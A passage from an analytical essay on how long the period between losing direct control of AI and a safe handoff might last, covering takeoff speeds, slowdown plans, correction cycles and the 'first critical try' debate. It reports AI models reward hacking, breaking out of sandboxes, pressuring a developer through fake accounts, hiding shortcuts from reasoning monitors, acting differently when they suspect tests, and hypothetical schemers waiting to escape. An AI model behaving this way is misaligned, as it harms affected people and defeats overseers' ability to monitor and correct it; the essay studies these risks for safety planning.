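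In the bumpy scenario, a fast software takeoff slows down after about three orders of magnitude, or three years of progress at the recent pace, and the slower loops take over. The length of the window then depends on whether the company crosses the gap before the slowdown. It does if the gap is one or two years of progress. If the gap is four years, the median values in Davidson and Houlden's model suggest the company might cover the first three years' worth in about seven months. It might then wait more than three years for the last tenfold increase, if that has to come from chips that double every year. During that wait, its AIs would be far beyond its control but still not good enough for a handoff.

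In the third, rapid scenario, a large software takeoff lasts months and produces AIs good enough to shorten the delays in making chips, so the slower loops are already running fast when software starts to level off. A company that counts on a chip shortage to give it time might find that its own AIs have ended the shortage.

There is some recent evidence against a naturally slow takeoff in the next few years. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its AIs at about twice the 2024–25 pace. Anthropic would have to slow down by a factor of four to reach half the 2024–25 pace.

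### Plans A to E

How long people could hold progress back depends mostly on who is willing to do it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made this into a scale, which has since become a standard way of talking about the available time. As Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets it out, each plan assumes less political will than the one before:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety |
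|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company | Little |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, and thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D. Under Plan D, a team with a small share of the company's computing power tries to get useful research out of the AIs and make a handoff plausibly safe without slowing the company down.

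For Plan C, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months, a wider range than Greenblatt's. It also extends the plan to a case where the US government regulates the companies as strictly as it can without losing to China or sabotaging China. Because the company would pause only at the minimum handoff capability, most of the months of its lead would come late, possibly after it had lost direct control. Under Plan A, most of the decade would come earlier.

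### Which period would *AI 2040* lengthen?

The most detailed version of Plan A is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to the summary in Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is based on the idea that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down so that the world is ready when it comes. Greenblatt co-wrote the scenario with five others. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) goes through the scenario and its supplements in detail.

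If nobody intervened, American companies in the scenario would automate coding in early 2030 and reach superintelligence in early 2031. In 2029 the US president instead proposes an agreement to China, and the slowdown goes like this:

1. In 2029, both countries declare their AI chips, send inspectors to each other's data centres and pause all new training. Existing models keep running. Most other countries join by the end of the year.
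2. In 2030, research resumes at a limited pace and in the open, so that other companies and outside auditors can see how each leading model is trained.
3. By 2035, AIs match top human experts in every field. The countries stop making them more capable and use them to work on alignment.
4. In 2040, people begin to hand institutions over to AIs they have learned to trust, and a careful move towards superintelligence begins.

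On the default path, AIs go from automating coding to outdoing top experts in less than a year. Under the agreement, this takes about five years, and people then spend about five more years with AIs at that level.

Most of this is preparation time. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that until people trust the AIs, safety depends mainly on keeping them in data centres they couldn't escape. Outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything these AIs did and report anything suspicious to people, and guards would search staff for storage devices. He does not expect this to contain a superintelligence, but thinks it could contain AIs at the level of top experts.

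The agreement raises the maximum controllable capability. That level depends partly on how much of a burden developers will accept from safeguards, and a developer with ten years can accept slow connections and constant searches that would be too disruptive for one with six months. If the level rises above the minimum handoff capability, the window never opens. In the scenario, however, safety arguments based on control start to reach their limits after 2035. A window might open in the late 2030s, but people would by then have studied AIs at that level for years.

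Eli Lifland compared the plans in a supplement, assuming that the US attempts each of them from early 2029. The letters mostly match Greenblatt's, but Plan B now means sabotaging China's AI programme to gain time. C+ is a slowdown of at least two months through American regulation, while C relies on the leading company alone to slow down by at least a month. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed. As Hamamoto reports, the last column gives the range of answers from five of the authors, and the other figures are Lifland's medians:

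| Plan | From automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

The lengths in this table mostly measure preparation time before the window opens, because they end when AI becomes capable of taking over, which is roughly when the window opens. Plan C adds only about five weeks to Plan D. Plan A adds five years, and far more than five years of work, because there is time to build up the workforce and the hardware. Lifland estimates that safety researchers would do a million years of work under Plan A and 200 years under Plan D.

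Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Other figures from the same group differ somewhat. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a 5% to 20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at about 15%. Lawfare notes that he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. All five authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely path, so Plan A's ten years are not a good forecast of how much time there will be.

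The economy can also grow quickly during a slowed takeoff. In the scenario, US output grows by about 50% in 2032 because people put millions of expert-level AIs to work, even though the agreement limits their capability. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto cites, seriously doubts that such growth is realistic. He may well be right, but the length of the slowdown depends on the limit on capability, which governments could also enforce in an economy growing at 5%. Even at the scenario's growth rates, takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's test, because output would double over four years before it doubled within a single year.

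### Could an agreement last ten years?

The plan also has to be completed before the agreement collapses. Alexander thinks such a collapse is the greatest danger of going too slowly. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before they lapsed in 2026, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

Secret projects set a second limit. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from the remaining 1.5%. Better technology sets a third limit, because inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough once an ordinary university could train a dangerous AI. Alexander concludes that the work has to be done within a decade or two.

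The estimate for secret projects seems the most fragile of these. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* asks how it accounts for a secret project that rushes to develop something new. If Kokotajlo is right that the first versions of a new kind of AI would be very inefficient, a secret project that found one and improved it might make a lot of progress with 1.5% of the world's chips. But most past improvements in algorithms have depended on large amounts of computing power, which a secret project wouldn't have.

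If the agreement failed, the next takeoff could be faster than the one it prevented. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the world might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power by then, which would shorten every later crossing. *AI 2040* proposes preventing this by making the new hardware easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the US would build its own in Mongolia. If one side broke the agreement, each would lose the data centres it had built since the agreement began, and the race would resume from about where it stopped.

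Some critics would rather stop altogether. Under what *AI 2040* calls Plan S, governments halt the development of leading AI systems for at least a few years and possibly indefinitely. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to this plan and says it might even be better than Plan A. Its main objection is that a halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that researchers would have learned less about alignment by then because they would have had only today's AIs to study. A halt would still add years to the preparation period while it lasted.

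Others doubt that the agreement would ever begin. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that the agreement requires political leaders to have accepted, by 2028, the AI safety community's view that superintelligence is coming and that any response must involve China. The reader thinks the US government might take over the AI companies instead, and that an agreement with China may be incompatible with keeping them privately owned. The policy commentator Séb Krier objects, in Hamamoto's account, that telling a plan as a story makes it look more coherent than it is, and that giving governments more power in the name of transparency has its own dangers. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan is meant to spread power and to change as people learn. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, also expects the plan to change in practice. If so, the plan's dates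 are best read as an example of how a slowdown could go.

In August the group suggested that the US might do better to regulate its own companies first and seek an agreement afterwards. One of its proposals would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Another, which Kokotajlo made to a Senate subcommittee in September, would cut the share of computing power that leading companies spend on AI research from around half to about 10%.

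It is hard to say how much time that cut would gain. People interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that even a tenfold cut would slow human researchers by only 40%. If so, a fivefold cut would stretch the time needed to cross a one-year gap to less than 20 months. But once AIs do the research, a fivefold cut also removes four fifths of the researchers. If labour and experiments are equally important, as in the formula Davidson and Houlden use, the pace of software research could fall to a fifth, and a one-year gap that depended on software alone would take five years to cross. The cut would therefore gain the most time after AIs had taken over the research, which is also when the window is likely to open.

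### Required and available time, plan by plan

The formula for the window's length, *g*/*s* + *v*, lets us compare what each of Greenblatt's plans offers with what a company might need. The table assumes a one-year gap and one month in reserve for the AIs after the handoff. The speed *s* is half the recent pace under Plan A, the recent pace under Plan B, double that pace under Plan C, as METR found at Anthropic, and triple under Plans D and E. The pause *v* is either three months or 16 months, and 16 months is the earlier estimate for 25 years of research when 5% of it has to go at human speed.

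| Plan | Available | Needed with a 3-month pause | Needed with a 16-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 120 months | 28 months | 41 months |
| B | 12 to 36 months | 16 months | 29 months |
| C | 2 to 9 months | 10 months | 23 months |
| D and E | Little or none | 8 months | 21 months |

Plan A provides more than enough time in both cases, although much of that time would pass before direct control was lost. Plan B provides enough time if the pause is short or the government gains closer to three years than one. Plan C falls slightly short even with a three-month pause, but would be barely enough with the 10 to 12 months at the top of the roadmap's range.

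This test is strict because it requires the successor to exist, with a month to spare, before a careless rival has an AI as dangerous as the company's own was when the window opened. A looser test requires only that the company not be overtaken. Under that test, the crossing does not reduce the company's lead as long as the rival moves at the same speed. Only the pause and the one-month reserve do, by a total of 4 months for a three-month pause or 17 months for a 16-month pause. A company under Plan C with a four-month lead therefore passes the looser test if a three-month pause is enough, but fails both tests if it needs a 16-month pause.

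The disagreement over Plan C is therefore largely about how much work remains. *AI 2040* gives estimates of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI that range from about 20% (Greenblatt) to roughly 70% (Kokotajlo and the scenario's lead author, Thomas Larsen), all based on the same few months. Kokotajlo expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and sometimes start a training run over, and these delays add up. He thinks a few months are probably not enough and isn't sure that a decade would be. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, thinking at 100 times human speed, could finish the work in a few years.

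The time available under Plan C may also be shorter than the table allows. *AI 2027* assumed that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its competitors. Hamamoto reports that the actual lead was closer to zero to two months when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. A company with a two-month lead that keeps one month in reserve can pause for only one month, which is too short for either pause in the table.

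### How long have developers waited?

So far, developers have waited for weeks rather than months. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its customers got a new model less than two months later than planned, and OpenAI can't have stopped development for long if it had the next one ready so soon. The two-week pause in one kind of training after July's security incident was shorter, but it did interrupt work on OpenAI's newest models.

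Support for longer delays has grown. According to Hamamoto, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry should deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities. OpenAI's two delays in 2026 were both shorter than the three-month pause in the table, and OpenAI made them while people could still correct its models.

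## Does a gradual takeoff give many chances to correct mistakes?

OpenAI's replacement of GPT-6.1 Astra was one round of finding and correcting a fault. People who expect a gradual takeoff hope for many such rounds before anyone builds an AI that could take over. If that happens, developers don't have to get alignment right the first time, and even a window of a few months might be long enough to find and fix their mistakes.

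### The case for trial and error

Christiano makes the best-known version of this case in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky had written about the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI that could kill everyone if misaligned. Christiano agrees that there will be such a try and that it has to succeed, but he thinks people can learn a great deal beforehand. Researchers can already build small models with deliberate faults, and they can set standards for understanding a model's inner workings and see how far they fall short. In his view, this lets them work much as other engineers do.

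What developers learn from weaker AIs is useful only if those AIs resemble the dangerous ones. Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as ability gradually rises, so no method has to keep working across a single leap from low to high intelligence. He also doubts that AIs will hide their abilities until they can strike, because training rewards impressive work and so selects against systems that hold back. Before any AI can design dangerous nanotechnology, people should have seen earlier ones do something only slightly less impressive. And by the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

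He compares training to animal breeding. If people had bred humans to be friendly and corrigible, he thinks those traits would quite likely hold across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, the traits might break down only at a level far beyond present human ability.

Deception seems the hardest fault to study this way, since an AI that was good at it would pass the tests. Sam Marks, who later led a research team at Anthropic, suggested in a comment on Christiano's essay that AIs may begin to deceive people before they can do it competently, which would give researchers some chances to iterate. If a model lies clumsily in March, its developer can study what lying looks like inside the model and test remedies before a better liar exists in September. Christiano argues that a developer won't notice the other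 problems unless it solves deception, after which it can study them in the ordinary way.

Even so, Christiano writes that no current plan for alignment is likely to work without a lot of iteration, and that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to learn. He also sees a real chance that AI goes from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within months. So even if he is right about experiments, there may not be time for many of them.

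### Starting early in order to go slowly

In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published the view that the world is safest if powerful AI arrives soon and then improves slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff*, an essay from the same year, reconstructs the reasoning behind this view, which relies on trial and error. On this reasoning, safety research is worth more once researchers have very capable systems to experiment on, and if progress is smooth, those systems can help to align slightly stronger ones.

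An early start to takeoff should also make its later stages slower. The world would have fewer spare chips for scaling up a new discovery quickly, and a handful of fairly careful Western companies could agree on a slowdown more easily than a larger, more varied group. On this reasoning, it is worth giving up some months before takeoff to gain more months during it. The two writers were making the best case they could for this view, which they did not fully accept.

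One reader objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly determines the speed and a company can at best make takeoff start sooner. The reply largely conceded this. Another reader guessed that every six months of delay now would mean about three fewer months with the stronger systems later. If so, hurrying is worthwhile only if researchers learn more than twice as much in a month with those systems as in a month with today's. A third reader guessed that they would learn ten times as much. The part of the plan that called for going slowly has not gone well so far, given how much progress at Anthropic has sped up.

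### Counting the cycles

One cycle of correction goes like this:

1. The company trains a model.
2. It tests the model, for example by leaving a password where the model could find it but has no permission to use it.
3. It finds a fault. The model uses the password in a third of the tests.
4. Researchers look for the cause, perhaps a set of training tasks that rewarded the model for getting past obstacles by any means, and change the training.
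5. The company trains the model again and repeats the tests.

The number of chances is the length of the window divided by the length of a cycle, rounded down. If a cycle takes six weeks, a four-month window allows two chances and a two-year window allows seventeen.

Cycles could get shorter as AI improves. AIs can read logs, invent tests and propose repairs much faster than people, and better software can shorten training runs. A repair also doesn't always require training from scratch. But some steps may stay at human speed, such as understanding what went wrong and deciding whether to believe the repair. Suppose a cycle at the recent pace of progress consists of *a* weeks of work that speeds up along with everything else and *b* weeks that do not. At speed *s*, a gap of *g* weeks takes *g*/*s* weeks to cross and a cycle takes *a*/*s* + *b*, so the number of cycles is

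*g* / (*a* + *sb*).

With *b* = 0, the speed drops out altogether. A tenfold faster takeoff would then have as many cycles as a slow one, only in a tenth of the time. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, a one-year gap has room for these numbers of full cycles:

| Speed of progress | Time to cross the gap | Every cycle takes six weeks | Only the two human weeks stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 weeks | 8 | 8 |
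| 3 | 17 weeks | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 0 | 2 |
| 30 | 12 days | 0 | 0 |

Whether a fast but smooth takeoff gives many chances to correct mistakes or none therefore depends largely on the two weeks. A company could try to eliminate those weeks by letting AIs judge the repairs as well, but the trustworthiness of those AIs is in doubt during the window. A three-month pause would add two more six-week cycles however fast the takeoff is, and the model would not become more capable while the company worked on it.

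Anthropic's releases give a rough idea of how long cycles take. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, followed by Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after that. At that rate, one full cycle would fit in four months, and eight to ten in two years. A company can run shorter loops between releases, so these intervals are closer to a maximum than an average.

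Outside testers work on a tighter schedule. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before they were published. In June, its hardest software tasks had been too easy to establish the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities. Krywko makes the general point in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even a cycle that finishes on time may find nothing if it uses last year's tests.

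### A bet on a small number of cycles

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes to rely on this loop for AIs at about the level of human experts, which would automate much of AI research. It assumes that researchers won't understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether any particular attempt will succeed, so it recommends that they become very good at noticing failure instead.

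Anthropic would train a model with its usual methods and audit it at several points during training, using many techniques at once. If an audit turned up a warning sign, such as the model tampering with its own rewards, researchers would look quickly for the approximate cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary, and try again. After release, they would keep monitoring the model and repeat this process if they saw anything serious. If attempts kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain publicly why alignment looked so hard.

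The proposal relies on two guesses: that the loop will probably stop producing warning signs after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model which no longer produces them is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic writes that it is "not certain" of this, and that the approach means largely giving up on confident, principled arguments for safety.

The second guess is the more doubtful one, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each test catches half of all misaligned models, that the tests fail independently of one another, and that they never flag an aligned model. The company keeps trying until a model passes everything. The chance that this model is misaligned depends on how often its training succeeds and how many tests it has:

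| Attempts that produce an aligned model | Two tests | Six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 12% |

With six tests, the company needs about two attempts on average in the first row and about nine in the second. At six weeks each, nine attempts take about a year. A long run of failures suggests that the company is in the second row, where a model that finally passes is more likely to have flaws that the tests missed.

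Repeated attempts can also weaken the tests. Every time researchers adjust the training until a warning sign disappears, they partly select for models that pass the test but still have the fault. If each test came to catch 40% of misaligned models instead of 50%, the 12% in the table would rise to about 30%. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of every test it lists might plausibly repeat this process thousands of times without much damage, while an unlucky developer with only two or three of the tests might be in trouble after a handful of rounds.

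Anthropic also wants researchers to build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past the full set of tests. If any model passes, the tests need improvement, but if none do, that is only indirect evidence that the tests work, because models can be misaligned in many ways and the researchers will have tried only a few.

Anthropic expects both guesses to become less reliable with systems that reason much better than people, because existing training methods may stop working on them and they may get around the tests in ways no human would think of. The proposal is therefore mostly a plan for the preparation period. It could also apply early in the window, because auditing a model's internal activity might still reveal bad intentions in a model that the company could no longer contain. By the time such systems arrive, Anthropic hopes to have aligned AIs that can take over much of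 the safety research.

### Corrections in 2025 and 2026

Developers have been running loops of this kind while they still had direct control, with mixed results. In an early case described by Anthropic, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Anthropic adjusted the training, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

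A larger improvement came in 2026. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 came only five months after Mythos 5 and is more capable.

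AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested.

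At Google, a correction made a model's behavior worse while appearing to work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by not mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, even when it took them. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of its hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

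Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, 11 of them silently. If the signs in its solutions are a fair measure, by the end it took 126, about 46 of them silently, which is roughly four times as many hidden shortcuts. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that more than half the problem was gone and begun the next cycle with a worse model and a less useful test.

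This was a small run that did not produce any model Google released, so it provides little evidence about how often such mistakes happen. But the explanation is fairly secure, because the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run where Google no longer applied the penalty to the reasoning. Google caught the error because it could measure shortcuts in two ways, while a developer may have only one way to measure a fault like scheming.

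### When the model suspects a test

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is much harder to interpret because Mythos 5.2 so often suspects it is being tested. AISI found that a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to 凤凰网, AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

Anthropic's own audit tries to measure how often a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considering it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looks for cases in which the model treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. The investigator found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for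 Opus 5. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test, but cheema complains that the company publishes almost nothing about whether Claude does, or in which direction its behaviour changes when it does not.

These figures allow a rough check of how much of the improvement test awareness could explain. If Mythos 5.2 had improved only by behaving perfectly whenever it recognised a test, it would have had to recognise a test, and act on this, in 92% of scenarios to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. The 96% figure is high enough for that, but it includes every case in which the model merely considered the possibility. If awareness shaped its behaviour in only 43% of scenarios, the rate would have fallen only to about 22%. To reach 3.1% overall, the model's rate in the other scenarios would then have to be about 5%, which is still a large improvement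 on 39%.

The three numbers come from different tests, and the tools for reading internal activity may miss some awareness of being tested, so this is only a rough check that the numbers are consistent. It suggests that much of the improvement is real, but the rate outside tests remains uncertain. If each new model is better at recognising tests, that uncertainty grows, and the developer learns less from each cycle even though the number of cycles stays the same.

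### What a cycle has to do to be informative

A cycle helps with later systems only if the fault appears in a model the company can test, somebody notices it, the company survives it, and the repair also works on stronger models.

Some faults can't appear early, because a scheming model would behave well for as long as direct control lasts. Marks's point about clumsy deception is a reason to hope that most such models would slip up while that control is still in place. But this depends on the models misbehaving too soon, and a model that judged its chances accurately would wait.

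Even a fault that leaves a plain record can go unnoticed for months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real company's systems during a hacking test that Anthropic believed had no internet connection. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents but missed this one because the search left out some of the tests that were online. It found the incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. By August, Mythos 5 had replaced January's models. The seven-month delay is longer than many of the windows in the earlier estimates.

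After the fake-accounts incident, AISI had time to fix its testing setup. It reported the incident on 4 August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then tightened internet access controls, began monitoring runs as they happened, and reconsidered how it designs such tests. Eight weeks later, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. The agents had done real harm, but they had not affected anyone's ability to stop them. In the period before trustworthy successors exist, a model that goes beyond its task in a fifth of runs might do so only once, if that first time takes away people's ability to stop it.

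The hardest thing to establish is whether a repair to one model carries over to others. Help Net Security's figures are slightly encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, so the good behaviour isn't limited to one model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also draws on experience with earlier models to argue that its current ones are unlikely to have a severe hidden fault, but it lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale as a limitation of that argument. Anthropic has not yet tried any of these repairs on a model that could get past all its safeguards.

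Suppose a cycle is informative if a fault appears, someone notices it, and it leads to a lasting repair. If each of these steps has an independent 70% chance of happening, only about a third of cycles are informative. A company with eight cycles would then have a 97% chance of at least one informative cycle, compared with 57% for a company with two, though one useful repair may be far from enough.

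Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* replies that the decisive step remains untested however much people learn beforehand. Marks restated his view in the comments on it in 2026. He accepts that there will be critical tries and expects several, because each new level of ability brings some chance of an irreversible catastrophe. If there were five such levels with a 10% risk at each, the total risk would be 41%. If work with weaker AIs halved the risk at each level, the total would be 23%. Marks thinks the effect of this work depends on how much time people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use it, and how similar those AIs are to the stronger ones. He and another commenter both see their disagreement with Yudkowsky as a matter of degree, about how much the lessons from weaker AIs will help when stronger ones arrive.

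## Is the dangerous interval short at any speed?

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker AIs. He argues that there will still be a first time that an AI could win if it tried, and that all the evidence people have by then will come from AIs that could not. He makes this case in his 2026 essay on irretrievability and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It goes roughly like this:

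1. People can learn from a failed test only if they survive it, so they test AIs that could not take over the world.
2. At some point, someone runs an AI that could.
3. That AI is in a different position from every AI before it. If it is misaligned and reasons well, it has a reason to act that the others lacked.
4. If it acts and succeeds, nobody gets to try again.
5. So safety methods have to work the first time they face such an AI, although nobody has tested them on one.

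None of these steps depends on how fast AI improves. Step 2 is also where direct control ends and the window opens.

Yudkowsky compares the problem to trusting someone with money. Lending a person ten dollars reveals little about whether they would steal a billion, even if their character stays the same, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing.

He also draws on engineering and war. In 1982, after NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent it new battery software. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapour had built up in its pipes over 11 months in space, which no test on Earth had reproduced. In 1940, France expected to have at least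 three days to bring up troops if Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, but the German army got through too quickly. The invasion was gradual, in that German units crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between the first unit and the last.

Viking is the closest parallel to keeping AI correctable. If an AI remains willing to accept correction, people can repair its other faults even after they lose direct control. A fault in that willingness would remove the means of repair, as the fault in Viking's antenna software did. Keeping AI correctable therefore reduces the number of things that have to be right at the crossing, but the willingness to accept correction is still one of them, and it is the hardest to get right.

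Having only one attempt makes failure final without making it likely. One reader of the essay pointed out that both sides in a war get a single attempt, and often one of them wins. Viking 1 itself landed safely on its only try.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about whether slightly weaker AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. Yudkowsky said it probably would, but that this might not help. His example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite. He wrote that an almost critical pile had existed "one hour earlier".

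In such a pile, each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones. If *k* is below 1, a chain that starts with one neutron contains 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons before it dies out. That is 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Once *k* passes 1, the chain keeps growing until something stops it. The reaction changes from one that dies out to one that can run away, even though *k* rises only gradually as the builders add material.

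Yudkowsky expects AIs' incentives to change in a similar way. A misaligned AI that could hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions would expect its operators to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious. An AI certain it could hide everything would not have that reason to hold back, and it might arrive only hours later. The ability to hide would improve smoothly, but the operators would not see a small rebellion before the large one.

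A sharp threshold can be predictable if people understand what produces it. The Chicago physicists knew roughly when their pile would become critical, because they could take measurements on piles that were still safe and extrapolate to the point where 1 − *k* would reach zero. But nobody has an equation for when an AI could win, and an AI may change its behaviour because someone is measuring it.

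### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's September 2025 review, argued that the book's case depends on a fast takeoff, though Yudkowsky had told her it doesn't. She reasoned that having one shot at superintelligence guarantees failure only if today's AIs are so different from it that studying them teaches people nothing. That would require a radical discontinuity, which she said the book barely defends. If progress is continuous, even fairly fast, she thinks people get more than one shot.

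*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by a writer at MIRI, points out that the takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. The writer compares superintelligence to a killer asteroid that astronomers spot late. Engineers would already know a great deal about spacecraft, but they would have time for only one attempt to deflect it. Similarly, the writer argues, work on today's AIs can be relevant without being sufficient. The writer agrees that a slow period of adaptation would help, but thinks it would give people practice on easier problems rather than a second attempt at the real one.

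The asteroid comparison mixes two problems, as a reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed in a similar discussion. An asteroid sets a deadline, but with enough warning, engineers could launch a second mission if the first missed. An attempt is critical in a stricter sense if making it prevents the next one. Developers face both problems. Their lead over rivals sets a deadline, which an agreement could postpone, but even a postponed crossing may prevent any further attempts.

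In the comments on the reply, Collier admitted that she had overstated the role of an intelligence explosion. She still thought the book needed a large discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and the ones before it. Sable, the AI in the book's story, spends one night thinking and emerges with a new desire and ability to escape. Another commenter answered that earlier AIs in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that Sable was the first capable enough to succeed.

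They were partly arguing about confidence. Collier complained that the book claims today's plans *will* fail, when its arguments show only that they might. The MIRI writer conceded that the book doesn't prove everyone will certainly die. A reader of *The Problem*, another statement of MIRI's position, argued that three years of work on near-human AIs would make it much more complicated to judge whether a takeover was likely. One of MIRI's defenders agreed that slow progress would give safety work a better chance, but thought the work might still be too fast and sloppy to save anyone.

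MIRI's side seems right that there will be a first crossing at any speed, but Collier also seems right that this doesn't make failure nearly certain, because the odds depend on how much the AIs before the crossing differ from those after it.

### Months, steps and crossings

Calling the dangerous interval short may mean that it lasts only a few months, that it contains only a few steps in capability, or that it consists of a single crossing nobody has rehearsed. Suppose an AI company needs one more year of progress at the recent pace before its AIs could win. The table shows what a sixfold difference in speed would change.

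| | Three times the recent pace | Half the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Months until the crossing | 4 | 24 |
| New models, if the company trains one every two months | 2 | 12 |
| New models, if it trains one for every three months' worth of progress | 4 | 4 |
| First crossings | 1 | 1 |

Slow progress always adds months to the dangerous interval, though there is still only one first crossing. It adds models only if the company keeps training them on a fixed schedule, so that each one differs less from the last. If the company instead waits for a set amount of progress before training another model, it trains the same number of models in a slow takeoff but has six times as long to study each one.

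In this last sense, the interval has no length, which complicates the question of how many months correction has to hold. If the first AI that could win has only been pretending to accept correction, it might stop pretending on the first day or wait a year to improve its chances. An AI that sincerely accepts correction might go on doing so for as long as people need. A company would therefore learn less than it might think from a first month without trouble.

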